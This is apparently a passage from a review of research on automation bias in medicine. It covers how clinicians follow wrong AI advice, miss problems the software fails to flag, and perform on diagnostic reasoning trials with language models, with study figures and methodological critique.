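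Clinicians may also change their answer for a good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents said they had revised their ratings because they trusted the AI over their own judgement, but about as many said it had pointed out something they had overlooked. The software is meant to prompt a second look at the image, even if that sometimes leads to a worse answer.

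The choice of denominator matters as much as the definition. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) counted only cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and physicians deferred to the AI in about 35% of them. This measure is probably the closest to what most readers understand by "following wrong advice".

| Study | What the researchers counted | Divided by | Rate |
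|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | Correct first answers lost after the AI disagreed | All assessments | 1% |
| Rosbach and colleagues (2024) | Correct first answers lost after wrong advice | All AI-assisted estimates | 7% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Correct first answers lost after wrong advice | Cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice | 35% |
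| Kücking and colleagues (2024) | Any agreement with wrong advice | All wrong recommendations | 39% |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* | First diagnosis matching wrong advice on screen | Consultations with wrong advice on screen | 57% |

The rate also depends on how the correct answer is determined. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found over-reliance on the AI in 15.6% of readings when participants were judged against the original labels on a set of medical images. The rate fell to 11.4% when the researchers excluded ambiguous images and to 7.8% when they also corrected labeling errors, so these two problems accounted for half of the apparent over-reliance.

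Researchers also have to choose which decision to score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents sometimes gave a breast image the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still chose the follow-up that matched the wrong estimate, which scoring the category alone would not have detected.

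### What "ten times more likely" means

A later paper by Kücking, Busch and colleagues, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (2026), appears to report the same wound experiment with a slightly larger sample of 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses. The researchers write that participants were "ten times more likely" to decide correctly when the recommendation was correct than when it was wrong.

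The figure of ten is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The odds of a correct decision are the number of correct decisions divided by the number of wrong ones. In the 2024 paper, participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations, so they were right on about 61% of those images, which gives odds of roughly 1.6 to 1. Ten times those odds is 16 to 1, or about 94% correct. The difference between 61% and 94% is large, but it means participants were only about one and a half times as likely to be right.

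Accuracy was more strongly associated with whether the AI was correct than with any participant characteristic the researchers measured. Participants were also more accurate if they had done better without AI, had relevant qualifications or had worked for longer. Trust in AI made no clear difference in this analysis, although in the 2024 paper people who saw more benefit in the system had agreed with wrong advice more often.

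### Autism referrals

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that highlights autism-related behaviour in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong.

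The second figure comes from only ten decisions, so one different answer would have changed it by ten percentage points. Participants were right 66.7% of the time without the software, slightly more often than with correct suggestions, so it is hard to attribute the results simply to good and bad advice. None of the overall differences was statistically significant.

Leroy and colleagues put more weight on the contrast between trainees and fully trained clinicians. When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees were right in none of their four decisions and fully trained clinicians in four of six. When it was correct, trainees were right in 11 of 16 and fully trained clinicians in nine of 16. The contrast was unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it fits what Dratsch and colleagues found with inexperienced radiologists. But four decisions are very few, and the wrong suggestions concerned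 just two children. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in one of those children's notes saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Two of six participants judged that case correctly with the software and three of six without it.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

Clinicians might defer to AI because it is a machine, or because they tend to accept advice from any credible source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, separated these possibilities by keeping the advice the same and changing its label. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half from an experienced radiologist.

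Labelling advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but inaccurate advice misled them to a similar extent under either label. Clinicians who say they distrust AI may therefore still be misled by its mistakes.

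Individual physicians differed a great deal. Among radiologists, 28% got both of their wrongly advised cases wrong and 28% got both right, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. Two cases are too few to label anyone as gullible or sceptical. There was also no unaided group for comparison, so some of these errors may just reflect difficult X-rays.

Later results on the effect of labelling advice as AI are mixed. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials but only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acted as second readers after a first opinion from either a human or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about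 twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. This is compatible with the findings of Gaube and colleagues, because the AI and the human readers made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to spot.

If wrong advice misleads clinicians about equally whether it comes from a person or a machine, automation bias may be partly a general tendency to rely too much on advice. AI can still change how often that tendency leads to errors. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas software can offer an answer on every case before the physician has formed a view.

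### What survives the objections

Sánchez raises three objections to the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues: the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient could be harmed by a mistake. At least one of these objections applies to most of the other experiments.

The first objection does not apply to the pathology and autism experiments, which used real mistakes made by real models. But real mistakes may be easier to catch than planted ones. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* lists 86 instances in which most of the radiologists contradicted the tool, and they were right in 76. The list leaves out instances where most of them accepted a mistake, so it shows that radiologists can overrule a real system but can't be used to estimate how often they fail to.

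The high error rate matters more, since half of the recommendations in the wound experiment were wrong. If participants were right on 61% of images when the advice was wrong and 94% when it was correct, their average was about 78%, roughly what clinicians achieve on this task without AI. The AI model in the related wound study was right 90% of the time, and with advice that accurate, the same behaviour would give an average of about 91%. The same people can therefore appear harmed or helped by AI depending on how many errors the researchers insert.

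Frequent errors could make study participants more wary, so clinicians using a more reliable system might follow a larger share of its rare mistakes. Clinicians may also underuse good advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

The absence of consequences could also bias the results in either direction. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have worked less carefully than in practice, and the images came without the patient's history, which might have exposed a wrong suggestion. But people who know researchers are studying them may concentrate harder than they would at the end of a long clinic.

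None of the three objections overturns the finding that wrong advice lowers accuracy. Studies have found this effect with both real and simulated AI, in several specialties, and when they measured unaided performance. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse on mammograms when the advice was wrong. The size of the effect in ordinary practice remains unknown.

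## Do clinicians check less, and miss more, when the AI is silent?

In experiments, clinicians miss more problems when the software fails to flag them than when they work without it. There is less evidence about whether they also check less. Wrong advice at least gives a clinician something to disagree with, but nothing prompts a second look when the software misses a cancer or a dangerous prescription.

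### How a missing alert comes to mean "nothing here"

Clinicians are partly right to feel reassured when the AI raises no alert. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women attending breast screening, 60 have cancer. The software marks 54 of the cancers and leaves 9,000 mammograms unmarked, so six of those 9,000 women have cancer, or one in 1,500. A radiologist could work for months without seeing one of the six, and might gradually search unmarked images less carefully.

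Suppose this radiologist would miss 12 of the 60 cancers when working alone. With the software and a full search of every image, the radiologist might miss only one or two. If the radiologist barely looked at unmarked images, they would miss six, which is still half as many as without the software. So people can check less and get better results overall.

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. These conditions are all common in hospitals.

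Omission errors are also hard to see. When a radiologist follows a false alarm, the mark, the recall and a biopsy that finds no cancer are all recorded, usually within weeks. A woman whose cancer both the software and the radiologist missed goes home with a normal result, and the cancer may take years to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), used 39 months of follow-up and found that the AI had flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Some of the rest were probably not yet visible at screening. Even after a missed cancer appears, nobody can tell from the records whether the radiologist would have found it without the AI.

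A randomised trial can detect such harm by comparing whole groups of women. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish screening trial, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer that appeared between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. This is good evidence that AI did not substantially increase missed cancers overall in that programme. But radiologists could still have missed more of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, if they caught enough extra cancers among those it did flag to offset the misses.

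### Ten mammogram readers and an eye tracker

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) looked at this group of cancers directly. Ten NHS breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

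On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (10 cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six found).

The gaze data changed much less. On the missed cancers, an eye tracker recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one part of the image) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. The researchers interpreted this as reduced search effort. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks, so the difference amounts to less than one fixation per mammogram. That seems too small to explain why readers missed four or five more cancers with AI. They may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

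*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling, because the absence of a mark looks the same whether or not the AI has missed a cancer. If the absence of a mark makes readers search less, they should also search less on normal mammograms that the AI correctly left unmarked. The test set contained only six of those, too few to reveal a small change.

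Part of the fall in sensitivity may also have come from readers becoming less willing to recall women in general. They correctly cleared 21% of the wrongly marked normal mammograms without AI and 39% with it, so recalls fell by 18 percentage points on these mammograms, compared with 32 on the missed cancers. The AI's low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35 out of 100, on which six of the 10 readers reported something suspicious without AI and only two with it. But everyone read without AI first, so the shift could also have come from seeing the cases a second time.

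Cancer was also far more common in the test, where two thirds of cases were cancers, than in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has it. The vision researcher Wolfe pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Readers in a real clinic might therefore search less thoroughly than these did. But the AI missed 35% of the cancers in the test set because the researchers had selected for its mistakes, so the 32-point fall is not an estimate of how many extra cancers a screening programme would miss.

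An older experiment suggests the same. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 film readers 60 sets of mammograms with marks from an early detection program. Thirty sets contained cancer, and the program had missed the cancer in 20 of those. The readers found only 52% of the cancers, far fewer than the researchers expected. To check whether the cases were just hard, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers without the program's marks. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for those the program had missed. The researchers could not randomise readers between the groups because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, but the design avoids having one person read the same case twice.

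*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) also tracked readers' eyes, but did not focus on the AI's mistakes. Twelve radiologists distinguished cancers from normal mammograms better with AI, without taking longer on average. They spent more time on areas that contained lesions, and low AI scores appeared to let them move faster through normal cases, according to DOTmed. Dividing attention this way is efficient when the scores are right, but could lead radiologists to miss a cancer that gets a low score.

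### Missed prescriptions and false alerts

In a prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues measured omission and commission errors in the same 120 senior medical students. Each student worked through nine patient scenarios, three without decision support, three with correct support and three with incorrect support. Every scenario included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The incorrect support gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one.

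| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Incorrect support increased omission errors by 33.3 percentage points in simple scenarios, 24.5 in simple scenarios with an interruption and 26.7 in complex ones, though these increases appear as percentages in the paper's abstract. In simple scenarios without an interruption, the share of students who missed the dangerous drug rose from 45.8% without support to 79.2% with incorrect support, a relative increase of 73%. The abstract's figures for commission errors, which range from 51.7% to 65.8%, are also percentage-point differences from the scenarios without support. Overall, students followed 64.3% of the false alerts.

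Students made more omission errors than commission errors, but false alerts changed their behaviour more than missing alerts did. They would have missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions without decision support, so missing alerts raised omission errors by only 29 percentage points. They seldom withheld a safe drug without an alert, so false alerts raised commission errors by 57 points. Correct alerts reduced omission errors by 41 points, more than missing alerts increased them.

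The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check with the built-in drug reference. They did not say which kinds of error the system would look for, so students had no specific reason to think that a drug without an alert was safe. In the scenarios without support, the students knew that nothing was checking their work.

### Did the students look?

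The system had logged each time a student opened a drug's reference entry and how long it stayed open. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the logs from the uninterrupted scenarios to find out whether the students had checked less.

Significantly fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when they had no software. In scenarios where students opened at least one reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when they had no support, 26.6% when the support was incorrect and 18.2% when it was correct. Each student worked under all three conditions in a randomised order, so this is fairly strong evidence that the support itself reduced checking.

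When no alert appeared for the dangerous drug, students who did not open its entry were more likely to miss it, although in simple scenarios without support the difference could have been due to chance. When a correct alert appeared, opening the entry made no clear difference. This is expected, because the alert had already identified the problem. Students who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their time on references, compared with 28.4% for students who made none.

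The researchers consider it very likely that less checking caused more errors. It probably did, but students' prior knowledge may explain some of the link. A student who already suspects a drug has a reason to open its entry, while one who doesn't know the danger may see no need. The experiment controlled who received faulty support but not who opened the reference.

Students often made the wrong decision even after opening the right entry. With incorrect support, 46% of students missed the dangerous prescription despite opening the entry that would have exposed it, compared with 35% without support. Nearly half of those who looked up a falsely flagged drug still withheld it. Human factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing". One explanation is that people who rely on a machine think less about the information they look up. If so, software that only makes clinicians open a reference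 would not solve the problem.

### The work of checking

Psychologists had an older explanation for why people stop checking. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, a pilot flying by hand may stop watching a gauge that the computer also monitors. On this view, someone with a single task should have enough attention left to check the machine.

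Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single diagnostic tasks too, and looked instead at verification complexity, the amount of work needed to check whether the machine is right. The two explanations are compatible. The work of checking seems to add up across simultaneous tasks, so multitasking may be one of several things that make checking too demanding.

In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Lyell and colleagues describe, people monitored either gauges with the danger zone marked or a display of raw numbers. They detected fewer failures with the numbers, which required them to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. Checking the absence of a mark on a mammogram is more like monitoring the numbers, because the radiologist has to search the whole image.

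The prescribing experiment supports part of this account. The students showed automation bias even though they had one main task and no time limit. Interrupting them with a dose calculation while they read a drug reference did not change their error rate, although the partly completed orders on the screen may have made it easy for them to resume their work.

The evidence on complexity itself is less clear. Students had three drugs to check in the simple scenarios and eight in the complex ones, and the share of their time spent on references fell from 33.6% to 19.5%. Judging by the median scenario times, they read references for very roughly a minute in both, which left less time per drug in the complex ones. Yet they made no more automation-bias errors there. The extra drugs may not have made the dangerous one harder to spot, since students without support missed it about equally often in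 both.

A separate analysis of the same experiment found that students who made omission errors had experienced less cognitive load than those who did not, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that overload causes automation bias. They may have missed the problem because they put in less effort, perhaps after deciding that the software had done the work. Lyell and Coiera's comparison of tasks across studies cannot settle the question either, because diagnosis and monitoring differ in many ways besides how much work checking takes.

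### Measured and inferred vigilance

In most experiments, if clinicians miss more with the software than without it, researchers conclude that they were less vigilant. But a radiologist can give the same wrong answer because they never looked at the cancer, looked at it without recognising it, or recognised something suspicious and deferred to the AI.

Direct measures can separate some of these possibilities, although they can't show what a person was thinking. An eye tracker can show whether the radiologist looked at the cancer, and a log can show whether a student opened the right reference. Time is a cruder measure, because radiologists may spend the same total time on a case while looking more at the marked areas and less at the rest of the breast.

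Few medical studies track where clinicians look. Of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review, only the one by Taib and colleagues did so. The two mammography eye-tracking studies had 22 readers between them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a 2024 simulation in intensive care, doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. Visible bad advice can therefore attract scrutiny in a way that a missing alert cannot. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 pilot study of chest X-rays, had only three readers, and its main analysis covered only cases where the software's marks were correct.

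## Does access to a language model improve or impair diagnostic reasoning?

Physicians with access to a language model have generally scored at least as well on diagnostic cases as physicians without one. Their scores fall when researchers insert errors into the model's advice. It is much harder to tell whether the model changes how physicians reason, because nearly every trial grades only what they write down.

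### How researchers mark reasoning

Researchers can check a mammogram reading against a biopsy. A physician's reasoning about a case of fever and joint pain, for example, is harder to score because it includes a list of possible diagnoses, reasons for and against each, and a plan for narrowing them down.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, adapted a method called structured reflection to mark all of this. For each case, the physician names three possible diagnoses, lists the findings that support and oppose each one, picks the most likely and suggests up to three next steps, such as tests. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, later reused the scheme, which has 19 points:

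- three for plausible diagnoses
- six for findings that support them
- six for findings that oppose them
- two for the final diagnosis
- two for the next steps

The final diagnosis is therefore worth only about a tenth of the score. A physician who lists three plausible diseases, argues well about each and then picks the wrong one could still get 17 points, or 89%, while one who takes the right diagnosis from a model but justifies it poorly could score much lower.

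Language models have shown a similar split between naming the final diagnosis and listing the alternatives. In the study described by 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026), models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the alternatives, because they settled on a single answer too early. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

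Scoring diagnostic reasoning also takes judgement. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, two physicians graded each case without knowing whether the participant had used a model, and met to discuss any large disagreement. Their agreement was good but far from perfect (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### GPT-4 in 2023

Goh and colleagues ran the GPT-4 trial described earlier in November and December 2023. Physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference of about half a point out of 19. The 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients, and all of them could use ordinary references such as Google or the medical site UpToDate.

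After allowing for differences between physicians and between cases, the researchers estimated a gain of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a gain of more than eight points or a loss of more than four is unlikely. There was no sign of harm in the final diagnoses either. Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of getting the diagnosis right (interval 0.7 to 2.8).

GPT-4 alone scored 92%, based on 18 answers, three for each case, using a prompt the researchers had refined in advance. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 used language models less than once a month or never. Clinicians had prepared the cases as tidy summaries, so neither the model nor the physicians had to question or examine a patient.

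The trial tested GPT-4, which is now an old model, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Even GPT-4 seems to have helped with decisions about treatment and follow-up. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that began the same week, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patient cases. Those with GPT-4 scored more than six percentage points higher than those with only their usual references.

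### Later trials with ordinary advice

Everett and colleagues gave the same six diagnostic cases to 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the model's analysis before answering averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing the model's analysis and revising their answers.

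The trial had no separate control group, so both gains are measured against 75%, the average for the first answers of the physicians who later revised. Their improvement of about seven points may come partly from taking a second look, which could have helped without AI. The ten-point advantage of the physicians who saw the model's analysis first is more convincing, because the researchers assigned participants to the groups at random. But physicians who know they will get another try may put less effort into their first answer, which would exaggerate that advantage.

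Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to the design of their system. They may be right, but nobody in their trial used an ordinary chatbot, and their participants had more experience with AI than those in the 2023 trial.

The averages also don't show how often physicians' marks fell. When physicians revised their answers, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of all cases). In 11 of those 12, the mark fell by a single point.

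The gain was larger in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o, also an older OpenAI model, listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was correct in 57.0% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

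The assistant's leading suggestion, whether visible or hidden, was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%). The doctors still seem to have benefited from the assistant on average, though some of its mistakes probably misled them. But the doctors working without it could not look anything up, so the comparison favors the AI more than a comparison with ordinary practice would. The paper also lists the assistant's maker among its authors' affiliations.

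Some of these gains may come from having relevant information rather than from the model itself. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, separated these effects by asking 250 physicians to plan treatment for nine patients each. The physicians had no help with three of the cases, material retrieved from a medical knowledge base for another three, and an AI system that used the same knowledge base for the remaining three.

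The plans scored 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with the retrieved material and 66.3 with the AI. The retrieved material alone accounted for about 60% of the improvement. This result is compatible with Sánchez's suggestion that AI should help most where errors come from gaps in knowledge. However, the score measures how fully a plan covered what an expert panel thought the case required, so it does not show that patients would have done better. The researchers developed the system themselves, and several of them work for a medical technology company.

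Medical students have shown the largest gain. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with a language model included the correct diagnosis in their top five suggestions 91.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for those using web searches and other ordinary resources. However, students could easily have copied the model's list, so their own reasoning may have improved much less than their answers did.

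| Trial | Participants | Help available without AI | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | Usual references | Reasoning score | 74% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | Usual references | Reasoning score | 75% | 82% (AI second), 85% (AI first) |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* | 13 physicians | None | Correct diagnosis in top three | 62.3% | 74.6% |
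| Wang and colleagues | 250 physicians | None, or retrieved material | Treatment-plan score out of 100 | 53.4, or 61.1 with retrieved material | 66.3 |
| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* | 68 students | Usual references | Correct diagnosis in top five | 47.1% | 91.2% |

None of these trials suggests that ordinary advice makes physicians reason worse on average. The size of the benefit is less certain, since it depends on the task, the measure and which resources the physicians without AI could use.

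### Real patients in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model with real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to have an AI assistant, built into the electronic record, that made recommendations automatically as they wrote their notes.

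The results show no clear effect on patients, with or without adjustment. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585.

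Experts also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the AI were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). This is the best evidence so far that a language model can improve diagnosis in ordinary practice. But the AI also made the notes more complete, so part of the gain may reflect fuller notes rather than better decisions. Clinicians with the AI were also slightly less likely than those without it to identify patients at risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers compared many such outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so that difference may be due to chance.

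The experts reviewed a sample of 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified 72% of the time. Because so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified decisions must have involved ignoring some or all of a good recommendation, so underuse was a much more common problem here than automation bias.

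### Planted errors

When a model is mostly right, we can learn little from an average score about what happens when it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial of 44 physicians mentioned earlier, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The physicians had received 20 hours of AI training, which covered writing prompts and critically evaluating a model's output.

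Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received the unmodified recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was −14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −19.7 to −8.3). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of −18.3 percentage points.

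The raw averages, 84.9% and 73.3%, differ by only 11.6 points. Raw averages treat every completed case alike, while an adjusted estimate usually comes from a statistical model that allows for other differences, such as how hard each case was. Goh and colleagues used a model of this kind. If the physicians who received the errors happened to complete more of the easy cases, their raw average would overstate their performance, and the adjustment would widen the gap.

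The 14-point difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the error group came with ordinary advice. If the whole loss came from the other half, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those cases after adjustment, or 23 points lower by the raw averages. Scores in the error group also varied more, as one would expect if physicians did well on some cases and badly on others.

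Because nobody worked without the model, the trial can't show whether the errors left physicians worse off than having no AI. If they would have averaged 70% unaided, even the faulty recommendations helped them overall, whereas an unaided average of 80% would mean the recommendations harmed them. The 74% that American physicians scored without GPT-4 can't serve as the missing baseline, because the cases, graders and physicians were different.

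The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because untrained physicians might have lost five points or 25. To find out, researchers would have to randomize both the training and the errors, then compare how many points trained and untrained physicians lost because of the errors.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students, some of whom worked without the AI's explanations. Misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having none. This is more direct evidence of impairment, but it concerns beginners. The nearest equivalent among practising physicians is the experiment described earlier, in which they abandoned a correct answer in about 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed and was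 wrong.

### When patients contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice an AI's mistake if their own patients' outcomes revealed it. The physicians were judging a treatment rather than a diagnosis, but both require revising a belief when the evidence contradicts it.

In the main part of the experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict who would benefit from the drug, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered under either label.

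The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

By influencing whom the physicians treated, the labels produced some of the evidence that seemed to support them. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 20 of the 30 highly sensitive patients recover and about 14 of the other 30, only because more of the highly sensitive patients had received a drug that worked. Comparing only the treated patients would have removed the difference. The physicians' average rating for the low-sensitivity patients was almost exactly right. They misjudged the highly sensitive patients because they left only about three of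 them untreated, and so had little chance to learn how many would recover without the drug.

Vinas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 118 other physicians and a drug that did nothing. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and rated the drug at 67.6 for that group. They treated 37% of the other patients and rated it at 47.2 for them. About 21 of the 30 patients in each group would have recovered whatever the physician did, so a difference in recoveries cannot explain the difference in ratings.

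These results show that a wrong AI label can keep influencing physicians despite contrary evidence. They don't show how much worse the AI made the physicians' judgement, because every participant saw the labels. Physicians rated a useless drug 47 out of 100 even for patients the AI had marked as unlikely to benefit, which suggests that much of the error had another cause. One possibility is that people often credit a treatment when most patients would have got better anyway.

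It may not matter much that the labels came from an AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made similar mistakes when the researchers did not attribute the labels to AI. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that a physician who knows nothing about the disease or the drug can reasonably trust a classification. In practice, clinicians could check the label against the patient's history and their own medical knowledge.

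### Confidence

AI advice often makes people more confident, which is a problem only if their confidence rises more than their accuracy. In the rheumatology trial, students' average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 after they used the language model, compared with 6.1 among students without it. The extra confidence was justified on average, because the students who used the model also got far more diagnoses right.

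When Teng and colleagues gave students misleading explanations, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so they could not have used it to decide which diagnoses to check again. In the skin-lesion pilot described earlier, general practitioners became more confident after wrong advice, even though their accuracy fell.

Physicians can also gain confidence from a model that is partly repeating their own views. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, about 97% of the physicians who answered before consulting the model said its recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. But they had pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses also appeared in the model's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model answered first. The model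 did not always disregard the physician's answers, although the researchers had instructed it to. Agreement from a model that has already seen the physician's diagnosis is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right than agreement from an independent colleague.

Fluent explanations seem to mislead clinicians less than they mislead laypeople. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

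### A worse answer or a worse process

Two physicians who write the same answer get the same score out of 19, even if they did very different amounts of thinking. One might form three hypotheses, look for findings that separate them and use the model to check for anything missed, while the other copies the model's list.

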